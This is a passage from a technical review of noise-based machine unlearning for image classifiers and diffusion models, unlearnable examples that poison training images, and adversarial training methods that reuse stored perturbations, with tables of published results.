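| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 35 |

The two vectors interfere somewhat here, but they don't cancel as they do in the toy example. Adding the second vector at a weight of 0.4 lowers the error rate on class 1 from 91% to 82%. The larger problem is accuracy on the other classes, which drops by 20 points when both weights are 0.6. Sun and colleagues describe this accuracy as relatively stable under moderate weights. The average of the three columns is highest at those same weights, at 91, but it counts forgetting twice and accuracy on the other classes once.

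The single vectors also do surprising damage to accuracy on other classes. At full weight, the vector for class 1 makes the network misclassify 39% of class 2 and leaves 69% accuracy on the rest, whereas test accuracy for class forgetting in the main CIFAR-10 experiment is 90.90%. The vectors in the two-class experiment were probably longer, or trained with less weight on the retained images.

### A random forget set

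Sun and colleagues also tried to make the networks forget a random tenth of the training images, once with a vector optimised for those images and once with a weighted sum of the class vectors. They report errors on the forget set, which the table converts to accuracy in per cent for easier comparison with the other columns.

| Network and data | Method | Forget images | Retained images | Test images |
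|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 94.50 | 99.88 | 94.24 |
| | Direct vector | 97.39 | 97.33 | 90.97 |
| | Sum of class vectors | 94.64 | 94.93 | 88.60 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet-10 | Retrained | 95.95 | 99.48 | 96.33 |
| | Direct vector | 97.73 | 98.29 | 95.82 |
| | Sum of class vectors | 97.73 | 97.93 | 91.41 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-10 | Retrained | 98.59 | 99.07 | 99.27 |
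| | Direct vector | 98.92 | 98.97 | 99.10 |
| | Sum of class vectors | 98.38 | 98.55 | 98.50 |

In the paper's first version, the table for the summed vectors has its column headings in the wrong order, so the retrained model's membership score of 11.57% on CIFAR-10 appears as its retained accuracy. The revision corrects the headings and also corrects the average distance for the summed vectors with VGG-16 from 1.49 to 2.47 points, because the earlier figure was the distance from the direct vector instead of the retrained model.

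The direct vector has the smallest average distance on CIFAR-10, at 3.01 points, and the sum is close behind at 3.14. But the retrained ResNet-18 is 5.4 points more accurate on the images it trained on than on the ones it never saw, whereas with the direct vector the network classifies 97.39% of the forget images and 97.33% of the retained images correctly, even though the vector's loss was designed to separate them. The sum brings the error on the forget images to 5.36%, almost exactly the retrained model's 5.50%, but does so by raising the error on the retained images from 0.12% to 5.07%.

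The vector makes the network slightly worse at everything, because randomly chosen forget images look like the retained ones and a pattern that is the same for every input can do little to affect the two groups differently. The average distance hides this problem because it compares each measure with the retrained model separately. It also differs little between methods in this setting. On CIFAR-10, a network fine-tuned on retained data misclassifies only 0.03% of the forget images, yet its average distance is 4.15, about a point more than the vector's.

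Plain noise can raise the forgetting score much further. Sun and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to the random forget images. The retrained model's error rate on them rose from 5.50% to 64.73%. The error rate of the network fine-tuned on retained data, which had forgotten almost nothing, rose from 0.03% to 56.75%. They note that noise lowers accuracy on all images but still conclude that unlearning is robust to changes in the forget images. The results are better evidence that the score can't distinguish forgetting from a general loss of accuracy.

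The membership score has a similar weakness. The test relies on the network's confidence, and Sun and colleagues found that perturbing the images raised the score even for the original network, before any unlearning. A high score for a forget vector may therefore mean only that the added pattern made the network less confident.

Gaussian noise does not explain the whole-class results well. The vector makes the network misclassify 97.88% of one class but only 2.75% of the retained images, and there is no reason to expect random noise to affect one class so selectively. For random forget sets, noise of the same length as the vector might work just as well, which would be easy to test.

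### Image generators

The 2026 revision applies the idea to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. A condition, such as a class label or a written prompt, determines what the image shows, and the network turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sun and colleagues add one part of the forget vector to the noisy image at every step and another part to the embedding of every condition.

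They tried two training goals for the vector, which resemble positive and negative noise. One pulls the network's output for the forgotten class towards its output for a different class. The other pushes the output away from the forgotten class, with no replacement specified. In the table, "still generated" is the percentage of images made for the forgotten class that a classifier recognises as that class. "Loss on others" is how many percentage points the same classifier's accuracy falls on images of the other classes. DiT is a large generator trained on ImageNet.

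| Part of the vector | Goal | CIFAR-10 model: still generated | CIFAR-10 model: loss on others | DiT: still generated | DiT: loss on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy image only | Towards another class | 99.3 | 0.17 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Noisy image only | Away from the class | 99.3 | 0 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Embedding only | Towards another class | 0 | 9.78 | 0 | 5.50 |
| Embedding only | Away from the class | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0 | 9.00 |
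| Both | Towards another class | 0 | 9.53 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Both | Away from the class | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0 | 9.00 |

Adding a pattern to the noisy image alone doesn't change what the model generates for the forgotten class. All of the forgetting comes from the change to the embedding, which has just 128 numbers in the CIFAR-10 model. Whether a pattern works seems to depend on whether it is added to the part of the input that carries the class, which is the image in a classifier and mainly the condition in a generator. Sun and colleagues instead explain that the image pattern can't single out the forgotten class because it is the same for every condition. But the embedding pattern is also the same for every condition, and a classifier's forget vector is the same for every image, yet both can single out a class.

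Neither goal is better in general. Pushing away from the class damages the other classes far less in the CIFAR-10 model, but more in DiT. The table doesn't include a mixture of the two goals, which would be the closest equivalent to MeGU's pair of noises. The DiT result is also sensitive to the retain weight, λ₁. When Sun and colleagues raised it from 1 to 10, the model generated the forgotten class every time.

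In the full tests, using the best goal for each model and five classes per model, the CIFAR-10 model still generated the class to be forgotten in 0% to 0.8% of cases, and DiT in 0.2% to 2.0%. In the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, a forget vector trained against nudity cut the number of exposed body parts found by a detector from 4,030 to 575, while SalUn, which changes the weights, cut it to 289. However, SalUn lowered a standard score for the match between image and text on ordinary prompts from 26.60 to 24.95, while the forget vector lowered it only to 26.41.

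These are the most recent results on how well a fixed prompt can steer a frozen model, and they are stronger than the results for classifiers. However, they support learned changes to the condition more than learned noise on the image.

### What the provider still has to do

A forget vector leaves information about the forgotten class in the weights. A linear probe trained on clean images would give the same results as on the original network, because the weights are unchanged. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and define the unlearned system as the network together with the vector. They present the arrangement as reversible, since removing the vector restores the original network exactly. That is a drawback for someone who wants their data gone, because the forgetting lasts only as long as the provider keeps adding the vector, and anyone who gets hold of leaked weights can run the network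 without it.

The provider also has to decide which inputs get the vector. In the first version of the paper, Sun and colleagues suggest avoiding the loss of accuracy by leaving the vector off data that doesn't need forgetting. But the provider would then have to recognise images of the forgotten class before the network sees them, and could just refuse to classify them. In the revision, they instead require the same vector on every input, which removes this problem but makes the accuracy loss unavoidable.

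A user who learns the vector δ can cancel it by submitting x − δ, because the provider then adds δ and the network receives the clean image x. Rounding and limits on pixel values would make the cancellation imperfect, but a small vector leaves most pixels within their limits. Sun and colleagues concede that the method may not withstand attackers who know about the vector.

The vector for each later request starts from the same unchanged network, so damage to the weights can't build up as it can with repeated fine-tuning. But the deployed system needs one pattern that covers all requests so far. Adding up the stored vectors worsens performance, as the two-class experiment shows, so the provider may have to optimise a new joint vector each time.

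Logit masking, the extreme baseline of Hatami and colleagues, is a simpler way to get the same behaviour for a whole class. It is just as reversible as a forget vector, never misses an image of the class and doesn't change the ranking of the other classes. Sun and colleagues don't include it among their nine baselines. A provider who controls the whole system would have little reason to prefer a vector that misses 2% to 13% of the class and adds errors elsewhere. A vector could be more useful when the material to forget has no output of its own, such as beetles within the class "insects". The classification experiments cover only whole classes and random images, so this case remains untested.

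## Unlearnable examples: what a network learns when noise is mixed into its training data

A network trained with UNSIR or MeGU may attach a label to the noise and learn little from the photograph. Some researchers cause this failure on purpose by adding faint noise to photographs before publication, so that a network trained on the noisy copies does badly on ordinary photographs. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) gave these copies their name and proposed them as a way for people to keep their pictures out of face-recognition systems.

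### Training the noise and a network in turn

The noise of Huang and colleagues lowers the loss for the label that the image already has. It is therefore positive noise for the true class, also called error-minimising noise. It may change no pixel value by more than 8/255, which people can hardly see. The objective is

min over θ of min over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

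Both the weights θ and the noise δ minimise the same loss, hence the name min-min. The source network trains on the noisy images for a few steps. Its weights are then frozen while each noise pattern takes several signed gradient descent steps within the allowed range. The two stages alternate until the network's error rate falls below a threshold.

Training alternates between the noise and the network because a fully trained network already has a loss near zero on its training images, which would leave the noise almost nothing to reduce. Early in training the loss is still high, and the noise can make the label predictable before the network has learned much about the image. When someone later trains a new network on the images with the final noise added, the noise quickly brings p_y close to 1. The weight gradient contains the factor p − e_y, so it shrinks towards zero, and the image's own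 features get little further training.

Huang and colleagues made the noise in two forms. Per-image noise is different for every photograph, while per-class noise is one pattern added to every photograph in a class. The table shows a ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on clean test images after training on clean or noisy images.

| Data | Clean training | Per-image noise | Clean training | Per-class noise |
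|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.02 | 8.22 | 95.98 | 9.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.77 | 19.93 | 94.95 | 16.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.96 | 14.81 | 70.50 | 3.95 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 60.42 | 12.20 | 76.52 | 2.70 |

Per-class noise usually does more damage than per-image noise, but its effect is less surprising because any pattern shared by all images of a class predicts the class, whether or not anyone optimised it. Huang and colleagues found that even random per-class noise ruined clean accuracy after about 15 epochs, whereas random noise drawn separately for each image did little harm. The per-image results are therefore better evidence that optimisation matters.

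### Maximising the loss instead

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) optimised their noise against a network that stayed frozen, a ResNet-18 already trained on clean images. They ran 250 signed steps for each photograph, again with a limit of 8/255. One version of the noise raises the loss for the true label, which makes it negative noise. The other lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, such as pushing every dog photograph towards "cat". In both versions the photograph keeps its true label in the training data.

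A new ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 6.25% on clean CIFAR-10 test images with the first version and 7.25% with the second. The same researchers measured 19.85% with the noise of Huang and colleagues and 90.52% with random noise. Guessing would give 10%, so a score of 6.25% means the network learned something systematically wrong. It classified 99.99% of the noisy training images correctly but only 6.16% of the same images without noise. With the second version, a network trained on dog photographs with "cat" noise classified clean cat photographs as dogs. It had evidently learned to recognise cat features in the noise and to associate them with the training label "dog".

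Huang and colleagues had also tried negative noise and found that the per-image form did not prevent learning. They used 20 steps to make the noise, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and simulated data augmentation during the process. Fowl and colleagues report that many other settings also work, so the number of steps may not fully explain the disagreement. Later results support Fowl and colleagues. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured 11.21% for adversarial noise and 24.17% for error-minimising noise.

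The choice between the two versions matters more when there are many classes. On the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, clean accuracy was 36.63% with plain ascent and 1.45% with descent towards a chosen wrong class. Fowl and colleagues suspect that ascent pushes images into a few classes, so the noise contains too little information about the label for a network to use. That would be the same drift as in the three-class example, where ascent on class 1 ended in class 3.

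### Is the noise a shortcut?

Noise that minimises the loss and noise that maximises it both spoil the training data. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for a property that the two kinds share. They trained a linear classifier on the noise alone, giving each noise array the label of its photograph. The classifier fitted 100% of the error-minimising noise, 91.5% of the noise made by plain ascent on the loss, and 100% of the noise aimed at wrong classes. The same kind of classifier fitted only 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs.

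The noise is thus almost linearly separable, and Yu and colleagues concluded that it works as a shortcut. To test this, they built separable noise without a network. They drew random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, one corner for each class, and turned each coordinate into an 8×8 patch of pixels. Making this noise for CIFAR-10 took less than three seconds. A ResNet-18 trained on photographs with the noise scored 13.54% on clean photographs, lower than the 19.93% they measured with error-minimising noise.

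I find it hard to overstate how much this result matters for reading the others.

 

The synthetic patterns contain nothing that a network learned about cats or trucks, yet they block learning about as well as optimised noise does. Poor accuracy on clean images therefore doesn't show that the noise encodes features of its class.

Noise does not have to be linearly separable to prevent learning. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, repeated the test on autoregressive noise, in which a rule generates pixel values from their neighbours. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of this noise, compared with 53.88% of clean photographs. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on photographs with this noise scored only 13.77% on clean ones. A two-layer convolutional network can sort autoregressive noise by class, so they suggest that simplicity describes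 effective noise better than linear separability does.

Separable noise does not work on every network either. According to Zhu and colleagues, a two-layer fully connected network scored 55.78% after training with Fowl and colleagues' noise, almost the same as the 56.15% it reached with clean images. Error-minimising noise did more harm, but the network still scored 32.50%.

A linear classifier can learn a shortcut without losing what it learns from the image. Suppose there are two classes, an image coordinate that indicates the correct class in 90% of photographs, and a noise coordinate that always does. Without the noise, training settles on a weight of 2.20 for the image coordinate. With the noise, the weight on the noise coordinate keeps growing, and the weight on the image coordinate ends up near 1.10. The classifier now labels every noisy photograph correctly. On clean photographs the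 noise coordinate is zero, so the prediction depends only on the image coordinate, and accuracy is still 90%. A deep network can lose more accuracy, because its later layers depend on features that the earlier layers may never have learned.

Zhu and colleagues propose a different explanation based on mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity gives about another. They estimated the mutual information between a network's features for clean and noisy images at 0.71 after training on clean images, 0.67 with random noise, 0.64 with error-minimising noise and 0.59 with the noise of Fowl and colleagues. Across methods, larger falls in mutual information went with larger falls in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This partly redescribes the effect, since a network that doesn't use the photograph will naturally produce features that contain little information about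 it. Their stronger evidence is that clean accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62% when they added a penalty on mutual information to the error-minimising objective.

Their own method makes the features of noisy images in the same class more alike, and it lowered accuracy to 9.95%. But this result also fits the shortcut explanation, because more similar features within a class make the label easier to predict. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) offers a third explanation, based on the sharpness of the loss, or how fast it rises when the weights change slightly.

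### What the network still learns from the photographs

A network with low accuracy on clean images may still have learned useful features that its last layer doesn't use. To test this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images, much as *ESC* does for unlearned networks. They also tried two ways of training on noisy images without learning to rely on the noise. The first, orthogonal projection, trains a linear classifier on the noisy images and then removes from every image the directions the classifier uses. The second is adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images in per cent.

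| Noise in the training images | Ordinary training | New last layer | Orthogonal projection | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, per image | 24.56 | 39.56 | 65.17 | 85.64 |
| Error-minimising, per class | 14.49 | 34.09 | 89.98 | 85.56 |
| Adversarial, per image | 7.96 | 69.99 | 14.74 | 85.32 |
| Autoregressive | 13.77 | 58.73 | 13.03 | 84.09 |
| Random, per class | 10.03 | 66.79 | 90.37 | 86.36 |

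A new last layer on an untrained network scores 35.97%, so the error-minimising noise left features that were hardly better than random ones, or slightly worse. The adversarial noise gave the lowest accuracy of the three optimised kinds but by far the best features. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which consists of features that networks use for classification. The network learns these features but connects them to the wrong labels, and a new last layer can correct the connections.

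The figures for a new last layer come from the best epoch of each run, which makes the features learned under some kinds of noise look better than they were at the end of training. With adversarial noise, the features kept improving during training, but with autoregressive and random per-class noise, useful features appeared in the first epochs and then deteriorated. Training time can therefore affect whether a network learns mostly from the photograph or mostly from the noise.

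Projection works best against per-class noise, because a linear classifier trained on the noisy images easily learns a pattern that every image of a class shares. Projection fails against adversarial noise. That noise is linearly separable on its own, but the classifier has to learn it from photographs, where it is faint and varies from image to image.

### Clean images, pretrained layers and other limits

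The results so far come from training sets in which every image is noisy. When Huang and colleagues added per-image noise to only 80% of CIFAR-10, the network still reached 86.85% accuracy on clean test images. A network trained on the clean 20% alone scored 84.30%, so the noisy images added only 2.55 points. The noise still made most of their content useless for training, but the clean images were enough for high accuracy. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) treats this dependence on a fully noisy training set as the main shortcoming of existing methods.

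The effect is clearer when one class is noisy and the others are clean. When Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way, its accuracy on the noisy class was 2.4% with error-minimising noise and 2.7% with their synthetic noise. Accuracy on the other nine classes stayed above 94%. The network could learn good general features from those nine classes, but it had no clean examples connecting those features to the tenth label.

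Features learned from other classes can also undo some of the protection. Huang and colleagues took a dataset of photographs of 10,575 people and made the photographs of 50 of them unlearnable. The trained network identified those 50 correctly only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for the rest. But its features could still be used to tell fairly well whether two photographs showed the same person, even for the 50. Huang and colleagues conclude that it is much easier to stop a network from learning to classify than to stop it from learning features.

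The noise is weaker still when the network already has good features. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) loaded pretrained weights into a ResNet-18, froze two of its four blocks and trained the rest on noisy CIFAR-10 images. With error-minimising noise, accuracy on clean images was 64.93% when the first two blocks were frozen and 43.15% when the last two were. With autoregressive noise, the figures were 79.27% and 12.41%. A network with no frozen layers scored 18.47% with error-minimising noise and 13.91% with autoregressive noise. Wang, Ni and colleagues describe that network as trained from scratch, so the figures do not separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of freezing.

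They explain the result by what the early layers respond to. Natural images have most of their energy in broad, smooth patterns, while the noise is relatively strong in fine detail. In the frozen early blocks, the features of an image with and without noise had a cosine similarity above 0.98, so little of the noise reached the layers that were still learning. Noise optimised through the pretrained weights passes through these blocks more easily. It reduced accuracy to 28% when training started from the same weights, but accuracy was 45% or more with other pretrained weights.

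The importance of fine detail may also explain why JPEG compression is such an effective remedy. When Zhu and colleagues compressed the training images at seven quality levels, average clean accuracy was 83.14% with error-minimising noise and 83.87% without any noise. Adversarial training works for another reason, which *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) identifies. Small further changes to a noisy image can raise its loss again, so the network still has something to learn. That paper adds an inner maximisation to the objective so that the noise keeps the loss low even after such changes. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues nevertheless reached 87.07% accuracy when training on its images, after adjusting the settings of adversarial training.

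### What carries over to unlearning

UNSIR resembles the experiments with a single noisy class. In both cases, every training example with a certain label contains noise, and the network assigns clean photographs of that class to other classes. This supports the sequence proposed earlier for UNSIR, in which the network comes to associate the label with the noise. The resemblance also suggests that UNSIR may not need negative noise, because the synthetic patterns of Yu and colleagues hid a class as well as optimised noise did. Random patterns labelled as the forget class would be a simple control. The parallel is imperfect because UNSIR's noise is not added to photographs and its network has already learned the class.

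That second difference applies to MeGU too. An unlearnable example works if the network never learns image features, but a network that needs unlearning has already learned them, and MeGU's gentle fine-tuning may leave most of them in place. A shortcut would then cause too little forgetting rather than poor accuracy on everything.

Pretrained layers probably protect a network less from MeGU's noise than from the noise in the experiments of Wang, Ni and colleagues. MeGU optimises its noise through the same weights that fine-tuning starts from, and noise made this way was the most effective in their experiments. MeGU also sets no fixed limit, such as 8/255, on how much a pixel may change.

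The labels also differ. In Huang and colleagues' work, the photograph and the noise both match the training label, so a network could learn from either. In MeGU, the photograph initially indicates the old class and only the positive noise indicates the new one, which should make the network rely more on the noise. Fowl and colleagues ran a similar test by training a new network from scratch on noisy images, each given the wrong label that the frozen network had assigned to it. The new network classified 75.69% of clean test images correctly, so it had learned from the noise rather than from the objects in the photographs. In unlearning, a network that learned this way would leave clean images in their old class.

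This did not happen in MeGU's whole-class runs, but it may explain why the variant with random labels forgot much less. One could test this directly by giving the fine-tuned network its forget images with and without the noise and counting how often it predicts the new label in each case. Fowl and colleagues made the same comparison with their noise and found a gap of almost 94 points.

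## Reusing stored noise while the weights change

Wang and colleagues make MeGU's noise before fine-tuning and never update it, although every training step changes the network they optimised it against. No published study appears to measure how the effect of such noise changes during unlearning. The closest measurements come from adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify images correctly despite negative noise. Computing that noise takes most of the training time, so researchers have tried many ways to reuse it.

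### What a training step does to stored noise

How the effect of stored noise changes as the weights change depends partly on the label paired with the noise during training. The table uses the earlier three-class classifier, with weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). It gives the probability of the noise's target class when the input is noise alone, before and after one weight update with a learning rate of 0.5.

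| Stored noise | Training example | Target class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, (−2.58, −0.42) | The noise alone, labelled class 1 (UNSIR) | 1 | 0.004 | 0.63 |
| Positive, (0, 1) | Image (2, 0) plus the mixture (−0.3, 0.7), labelled class 2 (MeGU) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Negative, (−1, 0) | The same MeGU example | 1 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

UNSIR's noise stops being negative noise after a single step, as intended. The MeGU step strengthens the positive noise because the training label is the one the noise already steers the network towards. It weakens the negative noise because forgetting shrinks the weight row which that noise opposes.

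Adversarial training resembles the UNSIR case because the network trains on the noise with the label that the noise makes less likely. Stored noise should therefore lose its effect sooner in adversarial training than it would if the weights changed without training on the noise.

### Carrying noise from one pass to the next

The standard method of Mądry and colleagues computes new noise for every batch of images. With K ascent steps per batch, training takes about K + 1 times as long as usual. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, avoid the extra passes by using one backward pass for two purposes:

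1. The network processes a batch of images with the current noise added.
2. Back-propagation computes the gradients for the weights and for the images together.
3. The weights take a descent step, and the noise takes a signed ascent step of size ε, after which any value outside ±ε moves back to the limit.
4. The same batch goes through again, m times in all, and the final noise becomes the starting noise for the next batch.

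Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of weight updates the same. The noise is always slightly out of date, because its gradient comes from the weights before the latest update. The effect of earlier noise also fades quickly, because each step has size ε, so two steps in the same direction take a pixel's noise to the limit wherever it started.

On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet trained with the free method at m = 8 reached 85.96% accuracy on clean images and 46.82% under a 20-step attack. A network trained with seven fresh ascent steps per batch reached 87.25% and 45.84%. Free training took 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 for the seven-step method. With m = 2, accuracy under attack was only 33.92%, so the noise evidently needs several steps on the same images to become strong.

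*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) warns that a network could overfit to one category if it sees the same unbalanced batch many times. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues had already raised the risk that repeating batches could cause forgetting. They found that repetition lowered clean accuracy even without noise, though only slightly for small m.

Noise carried over from one batch can still work on the different images in the next, because some patterns fool a network on many images at once, as *SORA* (2026) explains.

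### One shared pattern that changes with the weights

An earlier method by several of the same researchers relies on such patterns entirely. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, keep a single pattern δ for all images and look for weights w that solve

min over w of max over δ of the average of L(f_w(x + δ), y), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

They tried two schedules. The alternating schedule updates the weights with a descent step, then uses a second backward pass to compute the ascent step for the pattern at the new weights. This takes twice as much compute as ordinary training. The simultaneous schedule computes both gradients in one backward pass, as free training does, and needs almost no extra compute. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and on images with a universal perturbation optimised against the finished network.

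| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 | 56.4 | 3.9 |
| Simultaneous | 93.5 | 86.1 | 48.4 | 28.3 |
| Alternating | 93.5 | 91.8 | 49.5 | 42.0 |

Both versions update the pattern once per weight update, but they differ in whether the pattern's gradient comes from the weights before or after that update. Using the earlier weights apparently lowers robust accuracy by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.7 on ImageNet, where the network was an AlexNet. The ImageNet drop is a third of the robust accuracy, although Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues expected the order of the updates to matter little and call the CIFAR-10 drop slight. These appear to be single runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

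A pattern that never changes does worse. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports that training on a universal perturbation computed in advance only marginally protects a network against such perturbations. The network can learn to ignore one fixed pattern and remain vulnerable to the next one an attacker computes. At the other extreme, the survey reports that computing a new universal perturbation during training, with many steps each time, takes 20 times as much computation as normal training.

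### Continuing from the previous epoch

ATTA (adversarial training with transferable adversarial examples), a 2020 method, stores a separate perturbation for each image. In the next epoch, it continues from the stored perturbation instead of starting over. A few steps per epoch can then add up to a strong attack over several epochs.

Reusing stored noise only works if the old perturbations still have some effect. The ATTA paper found that adversarial examples from one epoch tended to remain adversarial in later epochs, even though the network had been training to resist them. It reported robustness comparable to that of earlier methods in a twelfth to a fourteenth of the training time on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and up to 7.2% higher accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

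Stored perturbations also have to stay aligned with their images. Training usually crops and flips images at random, so a perturbation from the previous epoch needs the same shift and flip as its image before they are combined.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, used old perturbations to fix a flaw in a faster method that takes a single signed ascent step per image. Single-step training can suddenly fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the noise stops fooling the network that is training on it, while stronger attacks succeed almost every time. In their CIFAR-10 runs, this happened at epoch 20 when the noise started from zero and at epoch 74 when it started from random values.

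They replaced the random start with noise from the previous batch, noise from the same image in the previous epoch, or a running total of the image's past gradients. They also added a regulariser that penalises different outputs on the starting noise and the updated noise. The table shows the two changes separately, giving a ResNet18's accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

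| Starting noise | No regulariser, best | No regulariser, end | Regulariser, best | Regulariser, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.07 | 0.00 | 46.80 | 46.80 |
| Previous batch | 43.30 | 42.08 | 47.47 | 47.17 |
| Same image, previous epoch | 43.39 | 42.84 | 47.94 | 46.83 |
| Running total | 43.99 | 43.26 | 49.00 | 49.00 |

Without the regulariser, reuse adds six to seven points at the best checkpoint and prevents the collapse, while training still takes 51 minutes. But the regulariser also prevents the collapse when the noise starts at random, and with it, reuse adds only 0.7 to 2.2 points at the best checkpoint. The regulariser raises the training time to 73 minutes, compared with 265 for multi-step training, which scored 48.68%.

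The second and third rows are the most informative about ageing. As a starting point, noise from the previous batch, which is almost new but belongs to other images, works about as well as noise from the previous epoch, which belongs to the right image but is an epoch old. The two rows would differ clearly only if one factor, the age of the noise or its match to the image, mattered much more than the other.

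The benefit of older history is less clear. The running total g is updated by g ← μg + s, where s is the sign of the current gradient and μ is 0.3. Each entry of s is normally +1 or −1, while the discounted past is at most 0.3/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.43, in magnitude. The past therefore can't change the sign of g, which is all the method uses. As written, the formulas make the last row of the table the same method as the row above it. The code may accumulate the gradients differently, or the difference between the rows may be variation between runs.

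*Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) lists other drawbacks of accumulating gradients. Even with periodic resets, the noisy images can drift further from the clean ones and lower accuracy on clean images. The stored gradient history also can't restore the training once the noise has stopped working.

### What reuse is worth now

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty fast methods and trained each three times under the same settings. The table gives average percentage accuracy under AutoAttack, training time on CIFAR-10 and peak memory on Tiny ImageNet. The two random-start methods take one ascent step and store nothing. N-FGSM draws its random noise from a wider range than FGSM-RS.

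| Method | Noise it starts from | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Time (s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step | New for each batch | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 7,027 | 4.56 |
| Free | Previous pass | 44.34 | 21.76 | 13.51 | 1,979 | 4.57 |
| FGSM-PGI | Earlier epochs | 49.89 | 26.29 | 19.55 | 2,647 | 18.57 |
| FGSM-UAP | Universal pattern | 49.44 | 25.84 | 18.90 | 2,552 | 4.58 |
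| FGSM-RS | Random | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 | 1,902 | 4.56 |
| N-FGSM | Random, wider range | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 | 1,941 | 4.56 |

Jia and colleagues' FGSM-PGI comes within 0.6 points of multi-step training on all three datasets in well under half the time. Free training no longer looks competitive, because it takes about as long as N-FGSM and scores three to five points lower. It matched multi-step training in 2019, but in Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results it matches only a weaker version that apparently lacks weight averaging. Researchers still use free training, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

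N-FGSM weakens the case for storing noise. It keeps nothing from one batch to the next, yet scores only 1.0 to 2.7 points below multi-step training. Some of FGSM-PGI's remaining advantage may also come from its regulariser rather than from stored noise.

The main drawback of keeping noise for every image is the storage it requires. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-PGI needs four times as much memory as the methods that store little or nothing. For the 1.28 million training images of the full ImageNet, one perturbation per image at 224 × 224 pixels would take about 770 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Jia and colleagues therefore used only the previous batch's noise on that dataset. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) also stores a single batch and combines it with newer noise through a momentum term. FGSM-UAP, from *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*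 (Pan and colleagues, 2024), instead stores universal patterns, either one for all images or one for each class or group of features.

### Learning the noise by descent as well

All of these methods use negative noise. *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training improves Adversarial Robustness* (Panda and Roy, 2019) trains the weights and the noise to lower the same loss. It keeps one noise template for each position in a batch, 64 in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and uses the same templates for every batch. Each template starts with random values between 0.8 and 1 and multiplies the image in its position. After each backward pass, gradient descent updates both the weights and the templates. At test time, the average template multiplies every image.

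A ResNet18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 scored 87.08% on clean images and 62.5% under a single-step attack with ε = 8/255, compared with 88.85% and 50.6% after ordinary training. Adding the templates to the images instead of multiplying the images by them reduced clean accuracy to 78.1%. The robustness figures are weak evidence, because networks that resist single-step attacks often fail against longer ones. Panda and Roy also did not freeze the templates partway through training, which would have shown how quickly they become outdated as the weights change.

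The noise here resembles the error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues. Their noise prevents a network from learning from the photograph, but this network learns almost normally, probably because each template is paired with images of every class in turn and so can't indicate the label. On handwritten digits, the templates developed a bright centre, which reflects where the digits are rather than which digit is shown.

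### Keeping, refreshing or updating noise in a short unlearning run

MeGU fine-tunes for three to five epochs at a low learning rate. No source tests different reuse policies in such a run, so what follows is inferred from adversarial training and the toy example.

Keeping the original positive noise is probably adequate. ATTA's perturbations stayed useful from one epoch to the next even though training worked against them, and MeGU's training should instead reinforce its positive noise. The losses in universal adversarial training are consistent with this, because a defence needs the strongest noise available at every moment, and slightly outdated noise can be weaker than that while still having most of its effect.

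It is more doubtful that the negative noise keeps working as the weights change. A low learning rate limits how far the weights move, but the network still goes from recognising most images of the forgotten class to recognising none, and the negative noise depends on the network's response to that class. By the last epoch the noise may be little more than a fixed disturbance, although the complete forgetting in MeGU's whole-class runs suggests that this does not do much harm.

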